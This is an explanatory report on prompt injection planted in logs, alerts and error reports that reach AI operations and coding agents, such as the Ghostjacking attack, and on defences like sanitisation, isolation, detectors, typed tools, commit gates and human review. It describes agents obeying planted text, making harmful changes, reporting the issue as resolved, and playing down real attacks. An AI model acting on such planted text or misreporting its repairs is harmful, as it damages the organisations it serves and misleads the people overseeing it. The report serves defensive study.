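At the DEF CON security conference on 9 August 2026, Tenet Security, an Israeli startup that sells protection against misbehaving agents, demonstrated an attack that uses requests a firewall has already blocked. Tenet called it Ghostjacking. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, a firewall from Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters web traffic, blocked the attacker's request and copied its text word for word into the firewall's log. When an analyst asked an agent to review the event, the agent read the text as a security finding that needed a repair. The repair redirected the target company's web domain to the attacker, and the agent reported the issue as resolved.

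Tenet reported that this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* adds that Claude Code was running Sonnet 4.6, the model that never obeyed a planted command word for word in Shah's trials. If Tenet made only ten attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, which is still well above zero.

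The agent also needed permission to change the records that direct a domain's visitors and email. Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible set-up, six of them in the Fortune 500. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) makes the much broader claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. The article also reports that 42% of those companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, a monitoring service, but a company can use either product without giving an agent permission to change it.

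Tenet's two other demonstrations required keys that many websites expose in their public pages. With a Datadog key, an attacker could plant a false alert that led Claude Code to run a command and leak passwords for cloud services. With a key for Sentry, which collects error reports from applications, an attacker could submit a false report containing a false fix. Sentry's own agent, Seer, adopted the fix as its conclusion and passed it to a coding agent, which trusted Seer and ran the attacker's code. Because the fix came from Seer, even a coding agent that distrusted raw error reports might have accepted it.

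### Comparing the results

| Study | How the text reached the model | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | failed requests to a running application | the agent proposes the attacker's repair | about 90% |
| Shah | placed in cloud records | the agent issues the planted command word for word | 0% to 86.2%, depending on the model |
| Pandey and Bhujang | added to log entries given to the model | the model dismisses or plays down a real attack | 0% to 96%, depending on the task and text |
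| Tenet | a request that the firewall blocked and recorded | the agent makes the harmful change | 90% |

AIOpsDoom had to get its text recorded and then relied on the agent to open the right record, whereas Shah and Pandey and Bhujang put their text where the model would read it. AIOpsDoom therefore tests an outsider's attack more completely. However, its test ended when the agent proposed an action, while the firewall attack continued until the agent had changed something.

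Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% in Shah's test and 90% in Tenet's. The two tests used different texts, and Shah ran the model in a simple test program while Tenet ran it in Claude Code. They also measured different things. A model could redirect a domain in its own words and still score 0% on Shah's main measure, and Sonnet did issue some dangerous command in 19.4% of his trials. Nobody has run both sets of texts through both set-ups, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. Still, a low score on a fixed set of texts is weak evidence that a model will resist a new one.

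Ordinary commands to disregard instructions did badly in some studies, and the others, except Shah's, did not rely on them. In Shah's trials, too, the obvious texts were easier to resist. The successful texts usually looked like something an operations team might have written, such as a diagnosis, a note from a colleague or a finding from a security scan.

### Repeated attempts

Even a low success rate adds up when an attacker can keep trying. For n independent attempts, each with probability p of success:

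```
P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

with p = 10% and n = 10:   1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%
```

An attempt here is one investigation in which the agent might read the planted text, so ten requests sent before a single investigation count as one attempt.

Independence is a strong assumption. The same 10% average can hide very different situations, as these invented cases show:

| What produces the 10% average | One attempt | Ten attempts on the same system |
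|---|---|---|
| every attempt on every system has a separate 10% chance | 10% | 65% |
| one system in five is vulnerable, and half of the attempts on it succeed | 10% | 20% |
| one system in ten always accepts the text, and the rest never do | 10% | 10% |

Shah's trials show signs of the third pattern. GPT-4o's average was 52.5%, but it resisted one text in all five attempts and obeyed another in all five. An attacker would probably have gained nothing by resending the first text, but switching to the second would have worked at once.

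An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts. Tenet had one AI agent attack another in separate sessions, and neither could remember earlier ones. According to SecurityWeek, each refusal revealed wording that the target would accept, until the attack worked. An outsider who plants text in a company's logs normally cannot see the agent's replies, but can rent the same commercial model and practise on it first. The first attempt against the company may then have a high chance of success. Practice would help less if the company's prompt, tools or model differed from those the attacker practised on.

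### Newer models and real targets

All the models in these four sets of tests have newer successors. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Anthropic has followed Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5. Current models would probably reject most of the texts used in the tests, but they may not reject new ones, given Sonnet 4.6's results with Tenet's texts.

The closest result on later models concerns source code. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on coding agents that were checking the security of a software library. Text spread through the library's code led Claude Code, running models including Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, to run the attacker's code. The same approach worked on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both agents were in modes that let them act with little human approval. These newer models can therefore still mistake planted text for part of a legitimate task. But a library gives an attacker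 far more room than a log field does, and the demonstration does not establish how often the attack works.

PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) describes all the reported Ghostjacking attacks as controlled laboratory tests. An earlier experiment by Tenet Security reached agents in use at real organisations. Tenet's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports 2,388 organisations with exposed Sentry keys and more than 100 agents that acted on the company's false error reports. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026) says that assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code, including one at a Fortune 100 technology firm. Tenet sells a defence against such attacks, and its count of agents that acted is not a success rate. The experiment still shows that some working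 agents, with their owners' real permissions, would run code in response to a stranger's error report.

Criminal use would be harder to count, because the harmful change would look like an ordinary repair by the company's own agent. To recognise an attack, an investigator would have to trace the agent's reason for the change back to a log entry, which is possible only if the company kept both the original telemetry and a record of what the agent read.

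## Defences: cleaning telemetry and limiting actions

Text planted in telemetry does harm only if it reaches the model, misleads it, and causes a person or program to change the system. Defenders can intervene at each stage. Some defences keep outsiders' text away from the model or warn the model about it. Others limit what can happen when the text does mislead the model.

### Replacing outsiders' text with labels

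Pasquini and colleagues designed a defence called AIOpsShield alongside their attack. It sanitises telemetry by replacing outsiders' text with neutral labels before the agent reads it. They argue that this is practical in IT operations for three reasons. A program writes only the kinds of record its developers defined, so a defender can list them in advance. Most records have a regular structure, so software can replace one field and leave the rest alone. Finally, agents rarely need the exact words that outsiders typed. This approach could not work for an assistant that answers questions about web pages, because it has to read the outside text.

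During setup, before the agent goes into service, a crawler lists the pages and forms that accept input, and engineers can add any it missed. A fuzzer then sends requests with a harmless tracer string in the fields it can fill, and causes errors so that the application logs them. AIOpsShield searches the resulting logs, metrics and traces for the tracer, including slightly altered copies, to find where an outsider could insert text.

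For the shop's login page, the setup might produce this (the example is invented):

```
typed as a username   TRACER-58213
found in the log      09:12:40  WARN  login-2  user "TRACER-58213" not found, client 198.51.100.4
template              <time>  WARN  <copy>  user "<username, UNTRUSTED>" not found, client <address>
```

A language model writes the template as a search pattern and names its parts. Real attack text may contain characters that the tracer lacks, so AIOpsShield replaces the tracer with five random strings and asks the model for one pattern that fits them all. A program tests the pattern, and if the pattern fails, the model tries again. Attackers cannot influence this stage, because the defender supplied all the outside text in these records. Pasquini and colleagues still recommend that an engineer check the patterns, since passing the tests does not prove that a pattern fits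 every possible input.

Once the agent is in service, AIOpsShield intercepts the result of each query. If a record fits a template, it replaces the untrusted parts and passes on the rest:

```
before   14:29:07  WARN  login-2  user "<a sentence blaming the payment release>" not found, client 203.0.113.9
after    14:29:07  WARN  login-2  user "Username#12" not found, client 203.0.113.9
```

The agent still receives the time of each failed login, the copy of the service it happened on and the address it came from. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can distinguish one username that failed 300 times from 300 usernames that failed once each. The original record stays in the log store, where an engineer can read it.

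AIOpsShield therefore keeps the agent from reading what outsiders write, although their text is still in the logs. Matching patterns takes little time compared with calling a model, so the main drawbacks are the work of setting up and maintaining the system and the loss of any useful information that the labels hide.

### How far the test results go

Setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel system and 132 for the online shop. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated the attacks that had worked in about 90% of runs. None succeeded, because AIOpsShield replaced every planted text before the agent read it.

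This is a good result against that attack tool, but the defence uses the same crawler and fuzzer as the attack. If the fuzzer never reaches a form, the tracer does not reveal the log field behind it, and the attack does not use that field either. The test was therefore unlikely to find gaps in the defence's coverage. A harder test would use a different tool, or people paid to get text past the templates.

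Pasquini and colleagues reply that defenders have the advantage, because they know the source code and can add whatever the fuzzer missed, while an attacker knows no more than they do. That is fair for code a company wrote itself, but less so for software it bought. Defenders also lose the advantage if they don't keep the templates up to date. If the next release rewords the login message, the old template no longer matches, and the username passes through unchanged until somebody repeats the setup.

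Some records have no regular structure. An error report may mix a customer's input with messages from several programs, in an order that depends on what went wrong. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that such records may not fit the templates. A stricter version of AIOpsShield could withhold every record that fits no known template, but it would also withhold new kinds of error message, which are often the most informative in an incident. AIOpsShield also does not cover tickets, runbooks or a compromised tool, and outsiders can still raise error counts by sending bad requests.

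To check that sanitisation does not make agents less useful, Pasquini and colleagues ran Flash with GPT-4.1 on 12 AIOpsLab tasks, three times each, without any attack. The agent solved 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it. Grouping the tasks by type shows where the successes came from:

| Type of task | Tasks | Runs solved without AIOpsShield | Runs solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
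| Localisation | 3 | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Diagnosis | 3 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Mitigation | 3 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The agent never solved five of the tasks in either condition, including all three diagnosis tasks. Its performance on diagnosis could not get worse, so the experiment provides no evidence about the stage where a missing detail would probably matter most. There were also few runs for the other stages. If the runs were independent, 36 in each condition would be too few to rule out a true drop of about 25 percentage points.

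The faults in the tasks, a misconfigured network port and an unregistered database user, also favoured the defence because an agent can diagnose both without knowing what any customer typed. It is therefore safer to conclude only that the experiment found no sign of a large performance loss on faults unrelated to customer input. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites the work more broadly, as showing that sanitisation blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance. Repeating the comparison with a current model would be more informative, because the model would solve more of the tasks.

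### When the removed text is the clue

Suppose the shop starts selling through a German partner site, and some payments begin to fail. The partner sends amounts in the German style, with a comma before the cents, and the payment service cannot read them. The log and two possible sanitised versions might look like this:

```
original           cannot read amount "1.299,00"
label only         cannot read amount "Amount#31"
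label and shape    cannot read amount "Amount#31" (8 characters: digits, one full stop, one comma)
```

With the label alone, the agent can count the failures and see that they all come from the partner's address, but not what the failing amounts have in common. If a new release had caused the problem, the deployment history might still lead the agent to the right repair. Here there was no new release, so the agent could easily blame the network or the payment service's code.

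The third version is a compromise in which a fixed program describes the hidden text using a short list of permitted terms, so an outsider can affect the description but cannot write a sentence in it. Designers would have to choose those terms in advance, and some faults would depend on a property they left out. Alternatively, the agent could report that the failures seem to depend on what customers sent and ask an engineer to read the originals, which is safe but slower.

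Sanitisation could leave some clues about customers' requests in place. One example is the number of images in each request, which was the clue in Anthropic's New Year's Eve investigation. A server can count the images and log the number in a field that outsiders cannot insert text into.

How much usefulness an agent loses depends on how often its task needs outside text. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) measured this for general-purpose work such as reading email, calendars and web pages. Its sanitiser stripped punctuation such as quotation marks and brackets from fields written by outsiders. Across six models, accuracy on harmless tasks fell from 81–85% to 68–72% for structured records, and from 98–100% to 67–81% for web pages. Accuracy fell because the tasks needed web addresses and file paths that the sanitiser had damaged. Incident work probably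 needs such text less often, but nobody has measured how much less on a realistic mix of incidents.

### Isolating outside text

Instead of deleting outside text, a system can store it separately and let the agent ask for it, as the telemetry format designed by He and Yu does. To test this protection, they planted 50 attack texts in web requests and error reports, and counted how often the agent obeyed:

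| Telemetry | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary text logs | 39 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| structured logs | 31 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| new format, as plain rows or through a gateway | 0 of 50 each | 0 of 50 each |

In 48 of the 50 trials with each version of the new format, Claude diagnosed the fault without opening the stored text. In the other two, it opened the text, which a marker identified as untrusted, and rejected it. The format therefore removes the second premise in most investigations. Once the agent opens the text, the defence depends on the marker and the model's judgement, and two trials per version are too few to test either. He and Yu describe the marker as a mitigation without a formal guarantee. The example they print is an order to disregard earlier instructions, so the result may not hold for a false explanation, which is harder to recognise.

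Unlike labels, this design lets the agent access the customer's malformed amount when needed, but developers have to adopt the new format.

A stricter kind of isolation uses two models. One reads the outside text but has no tools, and it passes only extracted values to the model that acts. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* tested this and other defences on general-purpose agents running GPT-5.2, using attacks that disguised outsiders' text as trusted data. The second model reduced successful attacks from 49.1% to 25.0%. It did not eliminate them, because the first model could extract a false value and pass it on. Three other defences show the trade-off with usefulness:

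| Defence | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| none added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| unpredictable markers on trusted fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| rules about which tool calls are allowed | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| strict tracking of every value that came from outside | 0% | 36.5% |

Strict tracking blocks an action when its inputs depend on untrusted data. In tests on agents that handled tasks such as banking and travel bookings, it stopped every attack but also most of the useful work. The exact figures do not carry over to IT operations, but strict tracking would probably block useful work there too, because legitimate repairs are often based on error messages, which are untrusted data. Pasquini and colleagues likewise doubt that defences built on rules about expected behaviour suit incident response, where nobody knows in advance which steps an investigation will need.

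### Detectors and warnings

Several companies sell or publish detectors that scan text for prompt injection. A detector addresses the third premise, since it is supposed to recognise planted text that the model might believe. In tests on text placed in telemetry, detectors caught very little:

| Detector | Tested by | Attack texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | Pasquini and colleagues | 0% |
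| Meta Prompt Guard 2 | Pasquini and colleagues | 0% |
| DataSentinel | Pasquini and colleagues | 15% |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | Shah | 1 of 32 |
| Google Model Armor | Shah | 0 of 32 |
| ProtectAI's open-source classifier | Shah | 1 of 32 |

Shah also set up Amazon's detector, but it does not inspect tool-call results, so it never examined the logs. The detectors did recognise Shah's texts when he presented them outside their log records. A high score on ordinary prompt-injection tests is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work on telemetry.

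Pasquini and colleagues saw no false alarms, and Shah saw one, from ProtectAI's classifier. Running a detector therefore does little to reduce an agent's usefulness, but a team that relies on one gets almost no protection from these attacks. The vendors may have improved their products since, although Google told Shah that its reward programme did not cover bypasses of its safety filters.

Warnings in the prompt do somewhat better. Pandey and Bhujang marked each log field and told the model that its contents were untrusted, which reduced the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 17.3%. Also restricting the model to a fixed set of outputs reduced the rate to 11.8%, while combining the markings with a filter that removed suspicious phrases reduced it to 13.2%.

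These averages combine very different results across tasks. When the planted text falsely claimed to come from the security team, the markings reduced its success at getting attacks labelled harmless from 68% to 15%. Against forged formatting in summaries, the markings reduced the success rate only from 96% to 75%, while the phrase filter reduced it to 27%. With restricted outputs, false claims of authority succeeded 33% of the time in the labelling task, compared with 15% with the markings alone, because a fixed list of answers doesn't stop the planted text from influencing which one the model chooses.

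Combining defences helps further. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models. Input filters, firmer prompts and output checks together cut the attack success rate by 90.4%, to 8.4%. These defences weaken the third premise but don't remove it, which is the main reason to limit what an agent can do.

### Restricting the agent's tools

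The simplest limit is to restrict the agent to read-only tools. It can then investigate the payment incident and recommend a rollback, but nobody can make it perform one. This removes the fourth premise for the agent, but not for the engineer who reads its report. However, even an obvious restart at 3 a.m. has to wait for a person.

Limits on an agent's actions belong in its permissions. An instruction in the prompt is weaker because the model may ignore it, as Llama 3.3 70B often did in Shah's trials. Even read-only access carries some risk, since logs and configuration can contain passwords. Zhao and colleagues propose that the broker that checks each tool call also remove secrets, and that credentials be kept out of the model's context window.

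An agent that does make repairs needs some tools that write. The risk depends heavily on whether it gets a general command line, called a shell, or typed tools, which accept only defined inputs. A typed tool for rollbacks might have this (invented) definition:

```
tool       roll_back
service    one that this team owns
version    one of the last three releases
effect     changes the live system, needs approval
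```

Planted text could not make the agent use this tool to install software from an attacker's website, because the tool has no input for a web address. The text could still make the agent perform a needless rollback. With typed tools, the fourth premise therefore covers only the harm that the permitted operations can do.

Typed tools also rule out repairs that nobody anticipated, such as restoring a missing firewall rule, which Amazon's agent could not do. For diagnosis, though, they may have little downside, and RCAgent's results suggest that they can even help a weak model.

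### Checking a change before it takes effect

If an agent keeps shell access, software can inspect each command before it runs. Shah suggests a policy that allows reading automatically, requires approval for changes, and blocks shell commands and changes to permissions. He expects this to prevent most of his attacks, even if nobody detects the planted text. He did not test the policy as a defence, and he says that checks on commands were partly successful but gives no figures. His software recognised dangerous commands by matching text patterns, which he calls brittle, and an unforeseen command could get past them.

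Checking the requested change itself is more reliable than checking its wording. The rules below draw on the three harmful repairs in Pasquini's experiments. These rules and their exceptions are illustrations and have not been tested as defences.

| Harmful repair | Rule that would block it | Legitimate repair it would also block |
|---|---|---|
| installing software from the attacker's source | install only from approved sources | an urgent fix that a supplier has published only on its own site |
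| returning to a version with a known security hole | refuse versions on a list of vulnerable software | a brief return to such a version to end a serious outage |
| weakening a security setting | refuse any setting below the company's minimum | switching off a faulty security check that is itself causing the outage |

Rules like these belong in a propose-commit split, a design in which the model drafts a change and a separate gate decides whether to apply it. Bilal and colleagues call the boundary a "verification wall" and describe the gate as a function:

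```
gate(change, evidence, policy, invariants) = allow or deny
```

The evidence is the agent's record of its queries and their results. The policy contains the organisation's rules, and the invariants are conditions that must always hold, such as "at least six copies of payment are running". The gate has to be outside the model's control so that no text the model reads can switch it off. Bilal and colleagues note that even a correct gate enforces only the rules someone has written down. It can still allow a harmful change if its information is out of date, the checking software has a defect, or the change goes wrong while being applied.

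A check can also go out of date before the change is made. Suppose the agent proposes at 14:35 to roll the payment service back to its previous version, and the gate finds that the old version can read the current payment records. At 14:37 a colleague changes the format of those records. An engineer approves the rollback at 14:40, and the old version cannot read them. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) treats an early check as provisional and repeats it at the moment of the change, while holding a lock. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) adds that a proposal should list the facts it depends on, and that the change should take effect only if those facts are still current and the gate still allows it. Unrelated changes do not invalidate the proposal, so they do not force the agent to start again.

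These checks protect against stale information, but a false explanation can be up to date. A gate could therefore also check where the evidence came from. Bilal and colleagues propose that the trust level of a source should determine how an agent may use it, and that an agent should not act on weak evidence. For example, a gate could reject any change justified only by fields that outsiders can write to. The tracer strings in AIOpsShield's setup already identify many of those fields. This rule would block a rollback whose only justification was a sentence in a username, but it would not help if the model also cited genuine error counts that the attacker had inflated.

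Automated checks add little delay, but engineers have to write the rules, and each wrongly blocked action prolongs an incident. There is little evidence about complete systems. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a cloud-engineering system with identity checks, narrow permissions and isolation. Every test run ended in either a verified deployment or, after a limited number of retries, a logged failure. This doesn't show whether the system would resist planted telemetry, because the change it leads to may deploy without any error.

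### Staged rollout and undo

A staged rollout applies a change to a small part of the system first. An agent might roll back one of the eight copies of the payment service, watch it for ten minutes, and continue only if that copy is healthy. Zhao and colleagues recommend setting the conditions for success beforehand and automatically undoing the change if it does not meet them. Both measures reduce the damage possible under the fourth premise. However, a correct repair reaches customers on the other seven copies ten minutes later.

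This works well against honest mistakes, which usually make something visibly worse, but an attacker may choose a repair that does no visible harm. An old version with a security hole can still process payments well, so error rates and response times look normal during the trial. If the attacker's own requests caused the errors, the errors end when the requests stop, and the repair appears to have worked. STRATUS's guarantee has the same gap, because a new security hole does not raise its severity score. The conditions for success should therefore include a security check as well as service health.

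Undo cannot reverse a theft either. If an attacker has copied customer records through the hole, returning to the newer version closes the hole, but the attacker still has the copies. Staged rollout and undo are worth having for ordinary errors, which are probably far more common, but they are weak protection against this kind of attack.

### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve each change stops an agent from doing harm unattended. Shah compares this to the common rule in cloud systems that two people must authorise a sensitive operation. Approval removes the fourth premise only if the reviewer refuses bad proposals, and nobody has measured how often engineers would refuse them in these attacks.

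A human reviewer may still miss a harmful proposal. The reviewer usually starts from the agent's own account, which may combine a false cause with accurate details that the agent looked up itself. Zhao and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to accept a fluent but uncertain diagnosis, among the known failures of such systems. Routinely seeing sound proposals makes the problem worse. If an agent proposes 40 sound repairs a week and an attacker gets one harmful proposal through to the reviewer in a year, the reviewer sees about 2,000 good proposals for each bad one.

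A second model does not necessarily help the human reviewer. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* tested one that checked an agent's actions and could refer them to a reviewer. It allowed 94 of 108 attacks and referred 14. It identified the planted data as the problem in only one of those 14. For the other 13 it gave unrelated reasons, which would have led the reviewer to investigate the wrong problem.

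What the reviewer sees therefore matters a great deal. Suppose an outsider's text has persuaded the agent to return payment from version 5.2 to version 4.8, which has a known security hole. A summary might state that a fault in 5.2 is causing the login failures, that 5.2 is indeed the version now running, and that 4.8 does not have the fault. Bilal and colleagues would give the reviewer a fixed set of items instead, filled in here with invented details:

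| Item | What the reviewer would see |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | payment from 5.2 to 4.8 |
| Preconditions | 4.8 can read the current payment records |
| Results of checks | 4.8 is on the list of versions with known security holes |
| Staged rollout | one copy of eight for ten minutes |
| Undo | return to 5.2 if errors rise |
| Links to the evidence | the claimed fault appears only in usernames typed at the login page |

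The third and last rows contain the facts that reveal the attack, and the summary omits both. Separate software should fill in these rows, because an agent misled by the planted explanation may leave out evidence that contradicts it. Reading the rows takes longer than approving a paragraph, so a team can require it only for changes that could do serious harm and let the agent restart a single copy of a service without approval.

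Approval also does nothing when the agent proposes no change. If planted text leads the agent to classify a real intrusion as harmless, the reviewer receives no request. Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring a model to cite the specific fields behind any finding that an event is harmless, and preventing it from recommending inaction unless a program can check the evidence. They would also have a person review such findings before anyone drops a serious warning. The review reduces the time the agent saves, since most warnings are false and a person would have to look at more of them.
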